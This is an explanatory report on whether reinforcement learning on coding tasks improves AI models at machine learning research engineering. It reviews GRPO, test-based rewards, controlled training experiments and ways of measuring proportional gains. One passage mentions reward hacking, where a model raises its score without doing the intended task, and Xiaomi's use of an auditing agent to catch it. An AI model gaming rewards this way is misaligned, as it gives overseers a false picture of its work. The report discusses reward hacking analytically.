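# Does reinforcement learning on code make AI models better at machine learning research engineering?

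## What is being trained, what is being tested, and what would proportional improvement mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by having it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, apply it heavily to programming because a computer can run code and check the result without a human reader. When a program checks the attempts, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Coding RL is RLVR on coding problems, chiefly programming contests and software repair, which means changing existing code to fix a reported issue and pass the tests.

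Machine learning (ML) research engineering covers building, training, debugging and improving ML models, and implementing experiments, including those from published papers. Some of this work resembles software repair. Replicating a paper, for example, involves a lot of reading error messages and editing other people's repositories. Other parts look much less like repair, such as working out whether a model learns badly because of a bug or a poor setting, or deciding which experiment to run with the next day of computer time.

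Whether RL on code makes models better at ML research engineering is a question about transfer, meaning improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. The answer matters to developers because they rely on this engineering to build their next model. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) presents large-scale reinforcement learning as a practical step towards models that expand their own capabilities.

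### How coding RL changes a model

Suppose a software library rejects 29 February as a date. The training software gives the model a bug report and a copy of the repository (the project's files and their history) in a sealed environment where the model can run commands. The model reads files, edits some of them, perhaps writes its own test, and stops. This complete attempt is called a rollout. The harness is the software that supplies the model's tools and prompts and returns the result of each command to the model.

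A contest problem needs a simpler setup. The model reads the problem and writes a program, and the attempt ends. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes training on single responses as a one-step decision process and contrasts it with agentic training, where each action changes what the model sees next. Repair is agentic, and its rollouts are long. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, describes episodes of tens to hundreds of tool calls before the tests first run.

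For each task the software collects several rollouts, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) used 8 rollouts per task. Xiaomi used 16, for 1,568 tasks at a time. A grader then runs the tests on each rollout and turns the outcome into a reward, which in *Rufus-Air* is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

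The model learns from comparisons within the group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the usual method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives rollout number *i* an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here *r* is a rollout's reward, *G* is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes a rollout's text and commands more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule limits the benefit of changing the model a lot in a single update. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model of similar size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second model.

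If two of eight attempts at the date bug pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If seven pass, each success has an advantage of only +0.38, and the one failure has −2.65. A success therefore changes the model more when successes are rare. *VERPO* (2026) uses a variant that subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the basic version, every word of a rollout has the same advantage, so training also reinforces any unnecessary steps in a successful attempt.

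Under pass-or-fail grading, the model learns nothing from a task it never solves, because if all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that the spread of rewards within a group drives the update, so a group with identical scores contributes nothing, however many of its rollouts were wrong. If each attempt passes with probability *q*, a group of *G* attempts has identical scores with probability *q*^*G* + (1 − *q*)^*G*. For groups of 8, Mehta and colleagues calculate this probability as 43% when *q* is 0.1 and 66% when *q* is 0.05. Doubling the group to 16 lowers these probabilities to about 19% and 44%, but requires twice as many rollouts.

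Partial credit softens this. Mehta and colleagues reward the fraction of requested checks that a rollout satisfies, so 3 out of 12 earns 0.25. For repository tasks, the reward drops to zero if the change breaks any test of behaviour that already worked, even when all the requested checks pass. Training can therefore reward progress before the model reaches a full solution, without rewarding it for breaking old features to add new ones.

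### Contest problems and repository tasks

The two main sources of coding tasks differ in what a model must do to earn the reward. For a contest problem, it must write a self-contained program that solves a well-defined puzzle within a time limit. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes contest problems that test dynamic programming, graph theory and similar skills, with hidden test cases that check both correctness and speed. The count in its text is 17,000 contest problems plus 8,000 bug-fixing problems, but its summary table lists 17,000 for code altogether. Good hidden tests take work to build. For problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder, whose original test cases are not public, DeepSeek had a model write candidate tests. Its engineers discarded the tests that known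 correct submissions failed, and kept a selection that known wrong submissions failed.

Repository tasks mostly come from GitHub, the site where much of the world's open-source software lives. A developer reports an issue, and someone submits a pull request, a proposed change that fixes it. By running the project's tests before and after that change, a task builder can sort them. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) gives the standard definitions:

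- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass after the fix. They check that the change resolves the issue.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after. They check that the change has not broken something unrelated.

Developers produce such tasks in bulk. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 24,667 code-agent tasks, which DeepSeek mined from millions of pairs of issues and pull requests. An automated agent set up each environment, and DeepSeek kept it only if the original fix made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing test to fail. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages. Tests can be flaky, passing on one run and failing on the next with the code unchanged, which would add noise to the rewards. Xiaomi therefore requires stable outcomes over eight reruns.

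A test suite is an imperfect measure of whether a bug is fixed. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) examines tasks in which the model never sees the tests that grade it. Those tests come from the pull request that originally fixed the issue, and they can require one exact error message even when the bug report allows several reasonable ones, so a correct fix with different wording earns no reward. Incorrect fixes can also be rewarded, including through reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the intended task. To find both kinds of error, Xiaomi has a coding agent attempt each task four times and an auditing agent compare every reward with its own assessment of the patch.

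Some coding RL doesn't run the code. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) scored each proposed patch from 0 to 1 by its textual similarity to the one the project's developers merged, with −1 for a badly formatted answer. This avoids building thousands of working environments, but it lowers the score of a correct fix that is written differently. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) uses execution results instead, arguing that they leave less room for shortcuts. Claims about how "coding RL" affects other skills may therefore rest on models trained with quite different rewards.

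### The parts of ML research engineering

ML research engineering is less uniform than software repair, and a model could easily improve at one part of it without improving at another. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates that depend on the hardware and the size of the model under study.

| Part of the work | Example | What a grader can check | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-climbing | Raise a classifier's accuracy on a fixed dataset | The final number, on data the agent has not seen | Minutes to hours, since a model usually has to train first |
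| Performance engineering | Speed up a routine on a graphics processor (GPU), or a whole training loop | Running time, plus a test that the output is still correct | Seconds for one routine, hours for a full training run |
| Debugging experiments | Find out why a model stops learning halfway | Whether the run recovers, and whether the agent found the true cause | Minutes to hours; some faults appear only late in a run |
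| Implementing a method from its description | Write a new network layer from a paper's equations | Agreement with a reference implementation, if one exists | Seconds to minutes |
| Replicating a paper | Rebuild the code, rerun the experiments, compare the results | A rubric: a list of criteria by which a person or a model grades work that no test can check in full | Hours to days of computing, then the grading itself |
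| Choosing what to try | Decide which of ten ideas deserves this week's GPUs | Expert judgement, or the results of the experiments that follow | Days to months |

Implementing a method from its description is the task closest to what coding RL trains. The agent works from a specification, hidden tests grade its code, and the result comes back quickly. If coding RL transfers to research engineering at all, the gains should appear in this row.

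Score-climbing tasks differ from repository tasks in a way that could help or hurt. On a repository task, the model never sees the tests that grade it and, as Mehta and colleagues point out, has to produce its own evidence that its solution works. On a score-climbing task, the agent can measure its progress as it goes, and much of the skill is in using a limited number of training runs well. Fixing a bug also has a natural end point, whereas accuracy can nearly always go a little higher, so the share of score-climbing tasks that a benchmark reports as solved depends on the threshold its designers chose for success.

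Software repair hardly involves choosing what to try, because before the model receives a bug report, someone has decided that the problem exists and is worth fixing.

Benchmarks rarely follow these divisions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports an internal test built from the daily work of more than 50 of the company's engineers. The test mixes tasks involving PyTorch (the standard ML library) and CUDA (the language for programming Nvidia's GPUs) with work in Rust and C++, and is scored with human-written rubrics. SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of 20 large projects on which an agent may spend up to 10 hours, includes ML engineering, clones of commercial products and reproductions of software libraries. A model could score higher on either benchmark by improving only on tasks unrelated to ML.

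### Controlled experiments and comparisons between released models

The cleanest way to find out what coding RL causes is to train one model on coding tasks alone and run the same tests before and after. Mehta and colleagues, who work for the data company Surge AI, did this with 1,700 coding tasks and Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with public weights. In the comparisons where they ran both versions themselves, they used the same inference software and settings, and only a small set of added weights differed. Wei and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct only on issue-solving. They also used the same pull requests to create worked examples for a comparison model, which learned to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning. This helps separate the effect of reinforcement from the effect of the material, but imperfectly, because the imitation data also included other coding and general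 examples.

These experiments also have problems. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 requests for new software features, Mehta and colleagues measured the untrained model at 26.5%, while the public leaderboard lists 31.0% for the same model and harness. After training, the model scored 43.4%. That is a gain of 16.9 points over their own baseline and 12.4 over the leaderboard's, and their paper uses the smaller gain as its headline figure. The company also sells the kind of training data it tested, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

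A before-and-after test can show that a training run changed a model's performance, but not that the coding tasks caused the change. Mehta and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by their group that trained a model on long office tasks with no software engineering in them. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-repair benchmark, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Some of what looks like transfer from code may therefore come from practice at finishing long tasks of any kind. Isolating the contribution of coding would require comparing the model with another copy that had the same amount of reinforcement learning on something else.

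Most of the available evidence is weaker than this. It comes from comparisons of successive released models, in which the newer model does better at both coding and ML work. Coding RL is one of several possible causes. The newer model may be larger, or may have had more and better pretraining (the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict huge quantities of text). The harness may have improved. The developer may also have trained directly on ML tasks without disclosing it, in which case a higher ML score involves no transfer from coding.

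Xiaomi's report describes its training methods in unusual detail and shows how many kinds of tasks are combined. A middle stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning used data that included records of agents working on coding, general, visual and research tasks. The reinforcement learning then mixed code with office workflows, visual design and cybersecurity, under a variety of harnesses. Over that run, the larger model's score on DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Comparing the two scores measures the effect of the whole mixture, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from code.

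Comparisons between companies are even less controlled, because the models differ in almost every way. On DeepSeek's internal engineering test, V4-Pro-Max passed 67% of tasks, compared with 47% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.5. The test has only 30 tasks, so the three-point gap between V4-Pro-Max and Opus 4.5 is a single task.

A correlation between coding scores and ML scores across many released models does not show that coding RL improves ML work. A better pretrained model tends to do better at both, so the two scores would rise together even if coding RL contributed nothing. The comparison is more useful as evidence against transfer. If coding scores rose over several releases while scores on a sound ML test with plenty of room for improvement stayed flat, a strong claim of transfer would be hard to defend.

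### Four ways to compare two gains

Even a perfect experiment would need a definition of "proportional" improvement. Coding and ML benchmarks usually report pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on a single attempt, and a model's starting scores on the two kinds of benchmark differ. In a hypothetical example, a round of coding RL raises a model's coding score from 40% to 60% and its ML engineering score from 10% to 15%.

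| Scale | Coding, 40% to 60% | ML engineering, 10% to 15% | ML score that would have matched the coding gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative growth | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 1.59 | 20% |
| Gain in percentage points | 20 | 5 | 30% |
| Share of the remaining gap closed | 33% | 5.6% | 40% |

The transfer is complete if we measure relative growth, but ML engineering improved about a sixth as much as coding in the share of the remaining gap closed. Someone who says that the gains "carried over in proportion" could be expecting an ML score of 15% or 40%, depending on which measure they mean, and people often don't say which.

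The odds of success are the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it. Coding's odds went from 40:60 to 60:40, which is an increase by a factor of 2.25. This factor, the odds ratio, combines two of the other measures. Relative growth depends only on successes, which multiplied by 1.5 in both fields, while the share of the gap closed depends only on failures, which fell from 60% to 40% in coding and from 90% to 85% in ML. The odds ratio multiplies the growth in successes by the reduction in failures, giving 1.5 × (60/40) = 2.25 for coding and 1.5 × (90/85) ≈ 1.59 for ML. It is the least lopsided of the four measures when one benchmark is much harder than the other, but few readers have any intuition for it.

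Real results show the same conflict. After coding RL, Mehta and colleagues' model improved from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and from 1.4% to 12.1% on its harder successor, Terminal-Bench 3. The improvement was larger on the easier set in percentage points (14.6 against 10.7) and in the share of the gap to 100% that was closed (45% against 11%). It was larger on the harder set in relative growth, where the score became nearly nine times as high rather than rising by about a fifth, and in the odds ratio (roughly 10 against 2.2).

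The "nearly nine times" figure may mislead because the untrained model solved only one task out of 74. If it had solved two, the multiple would have been half as large. On Terminal-Bench 4 it solved none, so the trained model's 7.6% is an infinite improvement by both relative growth and odds ratio. When a model starts close to zero, the raw number of tasks solved is a safer measure than any ratio.

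All four scales also depend on what the benchmark counts as success. On DeepSWE, Mehta and colleagues found that the untrained model's median failed attempt already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. With so many near-misses, a modest improvement in thoroughness can turn many failures into passes. The same improvement would barely change the score on a benchmark where most failures are far from passing.

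Another measure, the time horizon, is meant to avoid the arbitrariness of percentages. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Evaluators time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, fit a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time, and find the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

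If the slope of that curve stays the same, doubling the time horizon multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, so growth in the time horizon is closely related to the odds ratio. Suppose that each doubling in task length halves a model's odds, and that its horizon grows from one hour to two. Its success rate rises from 50% to 67% on one-hour tasks, and from 20% to 33% on four-hour tasks. The same change in the model would therefore produce a gain of 17 points on a coding benchmark made of one-hour tasks and 13 points on an ML benchmark made of four-hour tasks.

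## What do models gain elsewhere when they are trained only on coding tasks?

In a handful of experiments, researchers trained a model on coding tasks alone and tested it on other tasks. The models improved at other kinds of coding and, in one case, slightly at mathematics. Only one experiment included tasks that clearly count as ML engineering, and the researchers did not report results for those tasks separately.

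### Training on GitHub issues

Wei and colleagues published an early version of the experiment, SWE-RL, in February 2025. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for 1,600 steps, and in each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 GitHub issues. The prompt contained the full text of the relevant files, so the model wrote its edits in a single response.

To measure the effect on repair itself, the researchers gave the model the right files and one attempt at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues that people had checked. The success rate rose from 5.4% before training to 34.8% after it. (The 41.0% in the paper's abstract comes from a much more expensive procedure, in which the trained model wrote 500 candidate patches per issue and used tests it had written itself to help choose one.)

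Learning the answer format probably explains much of this gain. The original model used the required format for its edits only 12.2% of the time, and the trained model 95.6%. Among correctly formatted answers, the original model fixed 44% of the issues and the trained model 36%. That comparison favours the original model, which may have managed the format mainly on easier issues. Still, it is hard to see a large improvement in the repairs themselves.

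Wei and colleagues then tested five other skills, and ran the same tests on a comparison model that had learned by imitating worked examples.

| Skill (benchmark) | Original | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2 | 79.9 | 73.2 |
| Using software libraries (BigCodeBench-Hard, two versions) | 28.4 and 29.1 | 28.4 and 29.1 | 25.7 and 24.3 |
| Working out what code does (CRUXEval, two versions) | 60.5 and 61.9 | 71.6 and 75.5 | 68.4 and 75.1 |
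| Mathematics, strict marking (MATH) | 63.2 | 73.7 | 54.0 |
| Mathematics, lenient marking (MATH) | 70.9 | 73.7 | 71.7 |
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 86.5 | 86.8 | 85.3 |

The improvement in working out what code does is large, at 11 and 14 points. The improvement in mathematics is mostly another effect of format. Strict marking accepts only answers that follow the word "Answer:", and only the RL model consistently wrote its answers that way. Under lenient marking, which also accepts answers in a box, the gain falls from 10.5 points to 2.8.

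Library use did not change, although the paper's abstract lists it among the improved skills. Library use is the most relevant of the five skills for ML engineers, who do most of their work through libraries such as PyTorch.

The paper also claims that imitation made the comparison model worse on average, but that depends on how the mathematics is marked. Averaged over the five skills, the model lost 1.3 points under strict marking and gained 0.7 under lenient marking. It got worse at writing functions and using libraries, but improved at working out what code does almost as much as the RL model did. The contrast between reinforcement and imitation has some support in other work. Mehta and colleagues cite Huan and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning on mathematics transferred to other subjects better than supervised fine-tuning on the same problems.

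*Kimi-Dev* tested transfer to tasks more similar to the training tasks. It first trained a model on a fixed sequence of repair steps, then adapted it to work as an agent using up to 5,016 recorded attempts. It tested the model on SWE-bench-Live, whose issues differ more from the training data than those in SWE-bench Verified, and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers languages other than Python. Both benchmarks still test software repair, and the paper leaves broader generalization to future work.

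### Training on contest problems

OpenAI came close to isolating the effect of training on contest problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company took o1, its first large reasoning model, and gave it more reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems. OpenAI entered the resulting model, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. In simulated Codeforces contests, the extra training raised the model's rating from 1673 to 1807, or from the 89th to the 93rd percentile of human competitors.

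Choosing among candidate answers helped more than the extra training. When OpenAI rejected every program that failed the problem's public examples, the rating rose to 2092. A fuller procedure, which grouped programs by their outputs and ranked the groups, raised it to 2214.

The paper reports only contest results for o1-ioi. Its evidence on practical software work comes from comparing GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1 and an early version of o3. On SWE-bench Verified, o1-preview scored 8.1 points above GPT-4o, and the early o3 scored 22.8 points above o1. OpenAI concludes that reasoning skills extend from contests to real software engineering. But these models differ in far more than their practice at contest problems. For example, o1-preview wasn't trained to run code or edit files, so OpenAI had to test it inside a fixed repair procedure. The paper doesn't compare o1 with o1-ioi on SWE-bench Verified,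 which would have isolated the effect of o1-ioi's extra coding practice.

Results in the same paper also hint that contest skill and practical skill can grow at very different rates. Between o1-preview and o1, the Codeforces rating rose 415 points, from the 62nd to the 89th percentile. On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 projects using web frameworks such as Django and React, the share of tasks solved rose only 3 percentage points, to 63.9%.

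### Surge AI's 1,700 coding tasks

The experiment by Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI is newer and more informative about realistic work. Experts wrote 1,000 repository tasks, each with a list of requirements that hidden tests could check one by one. They also wrote 700 terminal tasks, in which the agent must produce something in a working command-line environment.

Kimi K2.7 Code was trained on each task about once, starting with the repository tasks, with no imitation stage beforehand. It was already a specialised coding model, so the experiment measures the effect of further training, and coding RL from scratch might have quite a different effect. The update rule was Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a relative of GRPO that limits how far the probability of a whole rollout can shift in one update, whereas GRPO applies the limit to each token.

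Surge's partial-credit reward gave no credit to a repository rollout that broke an existing test, so training made that rollout less likely whenever another in its group earned any credit. Terminal tasks had no existing tests to protect, so their reward was the fraction of criteria met.

Surge tested the model on six benchmarks before and after training. Four of them came out after the company collected its training tasks. Two ran under harnesses the model had not used in training.

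| Benchmark | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in points (95% interval) | Share of remaining gap closed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 439 of 731 | 474 of 731 | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) | 12% | 1.2 |
| DeepSWE, leaderboard baseline | 35 of 113 | 49 of 113 | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) | 18% | 1.7 |
| DeepSWE, Surge's own baseline | 30 of 113 | 49 of 113 | 16.9 (4.4 to 28.5) | 23% | 2.1 |
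| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60 of 89 | 73 of 89 | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) | 45% | 2.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1 of 74 | 8 of 66 | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) | 11% | 10 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0 of 66 | 5 of 66 | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) | 8% | infinite |
| SWE-Marathon | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) | 21% | 6.3 |

The gains don't shrink as the benchmarks get less like the training tasks. SWE-Bench Pro, which has the same format as the repository tasks, shows the smallest gain in points and the smallest odds ratio. Kimi K2.7 Code may already have had a lot of practice at such tasks, leaving less to gain from more. SWE-Marathon shows the largest gain in points, although its projects are far longer than anything in the training set.

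The SWE-Marathon gain is also only four tasks, and its interval includes zero. The results are more convincing when pooled. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so the table contains five independent sets of tasks. Mehta and colleagues estimate an average gain of 7.0 points across them, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 11.0. The interval accounts for chance variation in test results but not between training runs. Surge trained the model once, and a second run could have produced a noticeably better or worse one.

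Two of the "before" scores come from other organisations. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Surge used 67.4%, an average of three runs by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Another tester, Vals AI, found 67.0%, so the score looks reliable. But Surge never ran the original model on this benchmark with its own software, so a difference in set-up could account for part of the 45%.

Such figures can vary, as the DeepSWE scores show. The leaderboard runs each model through the full set of tasks four times, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks. Surge ran the original model once and got a score 4.5 points below the leaderboard's, a difference that could easily be chance in a set of 113 tasks. Without the two benchmarks that have borrowed baselines, the pooled improvement is still unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), though the evidence is weaker.

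Mehta and colleagues chose in advance which version of the model to test, tuned no settings on the benchmarks, and checked that no training task overlapped with a benchmark task. These precautions are sensible, but outsiders can't verify them, and Surge still has a commercial interest in the result.

### The ML engineering tasks in SWE-Marathon

Terminal-Bench 3 and its revision include ML as one of seven subject areas, but Surge doesn't break down the results by area. SWE-Marathon has a separate ML category. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, list five ML engineering tasks among the benchmark's 20:

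- Port a robotics model to PyTorch from JAX, another ML library, match its numerical behaviour, and then make it run faster.
- Rebuild a framework for evaluating text embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, and match the reference scores on 37 datasets.
- Fine-tune a small Llama model within 10 hours so that its score on an instruction-following test rises from about 0.26 to at least 0.45.
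- Write a fast GPU routine for one operation in AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins.
- Train a small language model that fits in 32 MB and predicts unseen text accurately enough.

These are good examples of score-climbing, performance engineering and implementing a method from a description. If the trained model had solved several, that would be direct evidence of transfer to ML engineering.

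Mehta and colleagues name only one of the newly solved tasks, a decompressor for the Zstandard file format, which has nothing to do with ML. Anywhere from zero to four of the trained model's five successes could therefore be ML tasks. Surge had no access to an A100, a type of Nvidia GPU that one of the 20 tasks requires, and scored that task as a failure for both models. It is probably the JAX port, one of the ML tasks, because Desai and colleagues measure the port's speed on an A100, although Surge used a slightly later version of the benchmark.

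Even a full list of the solved tasks would be weak evidence. In June 2026, Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, and no combination passed more than 30% of its attempts. They warn that one or two runs are too few to distinguish small differences. Results on a single ML task can also vary widely between models. In a separate series of trials on the JAX port, GPT-5.5 produced eight passing versions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed once in ten attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 failed all ten of its attempts.

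A better test would use benchmarks designed for ML work. MLE-bench consists of ML competitions from the site Kaggle, RE-Bench contains research engineering problems with a measurable score, and PaperBench tests whether agents can replicate published papers. The papers on SWE-RL, o1-ioi and Surge's coding run report no results on these benchmarks, nor any other measurement of how training on code alone affects ML research engineering. Any estimate therefore has to rest on changes in the trained models' behaviour.

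### A way of finishing work

Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts at the same task, one from before training and one from after it. They concentrated on tasks that only the trained model solved, and they describe four ways in which the original model fell short:

- It lost requirements. One task, which involved the web framework FastAPI, listed 20 of them. The original model built nearly the whole feature but defined two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of the 137 tests failed. The trained model passed all 137.
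- It tested only what it had built. A programming-language task required default values to work in both named and anonymous functions. The original model's code handled only anonymous ones, and so did every test it wrote.
- It broke things that had to keep working. Asked to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, it deleted two components that the specification told it to preserve.
- It checked its work against its own assumptions. On a two-dimensional physics problem, it assumed that one dimension was enough, and then validated its solver on data that it had built from the same assumption.

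The trained model avoided the last kind of mistake by creating independent evidence. For the physics problem, it chose a solution, worked out which input would produce it exactly, and checked that its solver recovered it. For the Zstandard task, where it had no reference program, it first wrote a compressor to generate test files. The median number of steps fell from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3, so the model wasn't simply working for longer.

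From these cases, Mehta and colleagues conclude that the training transferred a way of finishing work. The original model already had most of the subject knowledge. Such a transfer would help with ML engineering, where the same mistakes are common. Someone who evaluates a classifier on examples that leaked into its training data makes much the same error as the model with the one-dimensional solver.

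The comparison covers only tasks that training helped with, though, so nearly every change in behaviour will look like an improvement. The original model probably solved some tasks that the trained model failed, and comparing those attempts might show habits that got worse. The paper also doesn't count how often each kind of mistake occurred before and after training.

Some broader figures support the idea that the original model often stopped just short of a solution. Of its 83 failed attempts on DeepSWE, 59% passed at least 80% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% broke nothing that already worked. Desai and colleagues found signs of inadequate checking in 524 of the 526 failed SWE-Marathon attempts they analysed. The SWE-Marathon figure is less informative than it looks, because a single AI model assigned the labels, and a label that applies to almost every failure can't explain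 why some attempts fail and others succeed.

If training teaches habits of this kind, practice at long tasks outside programming should improve coding too. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) found such an effect in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. In the run mentioned earlier, training the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web browsing raised its SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%.

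The 5.8-point gain is larger than the 4.7 points that Kimi K2.7 Code gained on the same benchmark from training on 1,700 coding tasks. The odds ratio is also larger (1.4 against 1.2), but the share of the remaining gap to 100% that was closed is smaller (7% against 12%). The two models started from such different scores that these figures are a poor basis for ranking the two kinds of training, though it is surprising that the results are even roughly similar.

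Office training and coding training differ much more in their effect on command-line work. Office training added 2.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2, while coding training added 14.6 on its revision, Terminal-Bench 2.1. The coding run included 700 tasks in that style, so familiarity with the type of work probably helps there in a way that general habits don't.

The office-trained model changed how it worked on code. Over the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) attribute this to better "goal-directed execution". They use the term to mean choosing the right immediate goal, tracking the situation accurately, remembering the larger requirements, and checking the result.

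One office task asked for conversion rates, the share of clicks that led to a store visit. The original model divided clicks by visits and reported rates above 100%. The trained model worked out the order of events and divided visits by clicks. On a software task, the trained model found and used functions that already did what the specification required, while the original model rewrote the logic and changed behaviour it should have left alone.

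Ritchie and colleagues call the link between long tasks and better coding a hypothesis, and the experiment has weaknesses that justify their caution. Before the reinforcement learning, Qwen learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a different model, Kimi K2.6. The researchers didn't test the two stages separately, so Qwen may have picked up its habits, including running tests, from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The reward also gave weak attempts up to 0.40 for using tools and finishing normally, which may have taught Qwen to put in more effort. Like the coding experiment, this one was a single training run.

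### New ability or better odds

Researchers have long disputed whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do new things or only makes it do what it already could more reliably. According to Mehta and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue for the second view, attributing much of the gain in pass@1 on reasoning tasks to training that concentrates probability on solutions the original model could already produce.

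The difference becomes visible when a model gets many attempts. If it solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If *p* is 2%, the model will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. If training raises *p* to 50%, pass@1 becomes 25 times as high, while the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts only rises from 87% to nearly 100%. Whether the model seems to have gained a new ability therefore depends on how many attempts are measured.

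OpenAI's contest results show how much ability can be hidden in this way. With 50 submissions per problem at the IOI, o1-ioi scored 213 points. With 10,000, it scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold. The model could already write good enough programs but couldn't reliably pick them out. An o3 model later scored 396 with only 50 submissions per problem. This looks like concentration, although o3 had so much additional training that it may well have learned new things too.

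SWE-RL reports a similar result on a smaller scale. Wei and colleagues took 20 answers from the original Llama model, discarded the badly formatted ones and used a majority vote among the rest. This raised repair success from 5.4% to 16.6% without any training. The trained model still achieved more than twice that in one attempt, but the gap doesn't prove that it had learned anything new, because a vote can miss a correct answer that appears only once or twice.

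Surge's experiment can't settle the matter, because each model had only one attempt at each task. Even the original model's score of 0 out of 66 on Terminal-Bench 4 is compatible with an average success rate of about 4%. The near-misses on DeepSWE fit the concentration view quite well, because a model that misses one of 20 requirements on one attempt will probably meet it on some others. To find out, Surge would have to give both versions many attempts at each task and see whether the trained model solves any that the original never does.

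How much a higher success rate per attempt helps with ML engineering depends on the work. If each attempt at replicating a paper takes days of GPU time, running 100 of them is impractical, so a model that succeeds half the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 2% of the time, whether or not it has learned anything new. A higher success rate matters less when the task is to improve a score and experiments are quick, because the agent can try several approaches, measure them and keep the best. And if the original model would never produce the right explanation for a failed training run, making it more reliable at what it can already do won't help.

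## Why is ML engineering harder to train by reinforcement learning than software repair?

Grading a software repair usually takes seconds, because the grader only has to run a test suite. An ML engineering attempt may require training a model before there is anything to grade, and the resulting score depends partly on luck. Researchers have still trained models directly on ML tasks, mostly by shrinking the tasks or by rewarding one step at a time. Some of the gains look large, but none of the studies ran the comparison needed to show that coding RL had left most of ML engineering unlearned.

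### The cost of one attempt

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, measured how long model-written code takes to run on 60 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. The average was 196 seconds per execution. The competitions' datasets are large, with about 4 million samples on average. An agent runs code many times in one rollout, and GRPO needs several rollouts of each task, so the cost multiplies:

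$$8 \text{ rollouts} \times 20 \text{ steps} \times 200 \text{ seconds} = 32{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 8.9 \text{ hours}$$

| Execution time on one GPU | At 200 seconds a step | At 15 seconds a step |
|---|---|---|
| One rollout of 20 steps | 67 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Eight rollouts of one task | 8.9 hours | 40 minutes |
| One update of the model, using 16 tasks | 142 hours | 11 hours |
| 100 updates | 593 days | 44 days |

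The last two rows use the batch size and number of updates that Zhou and colleagues chose. They made only four rollouts per task, which halves the totals. The figures are upper limits, since some rollouts stop early and some code crashes immediately. Running the rollouts in parallel takes less time but doesn't reduce the total compute. Even with 128 GPUs, each update at 200 seconds a step would still take over an hour.

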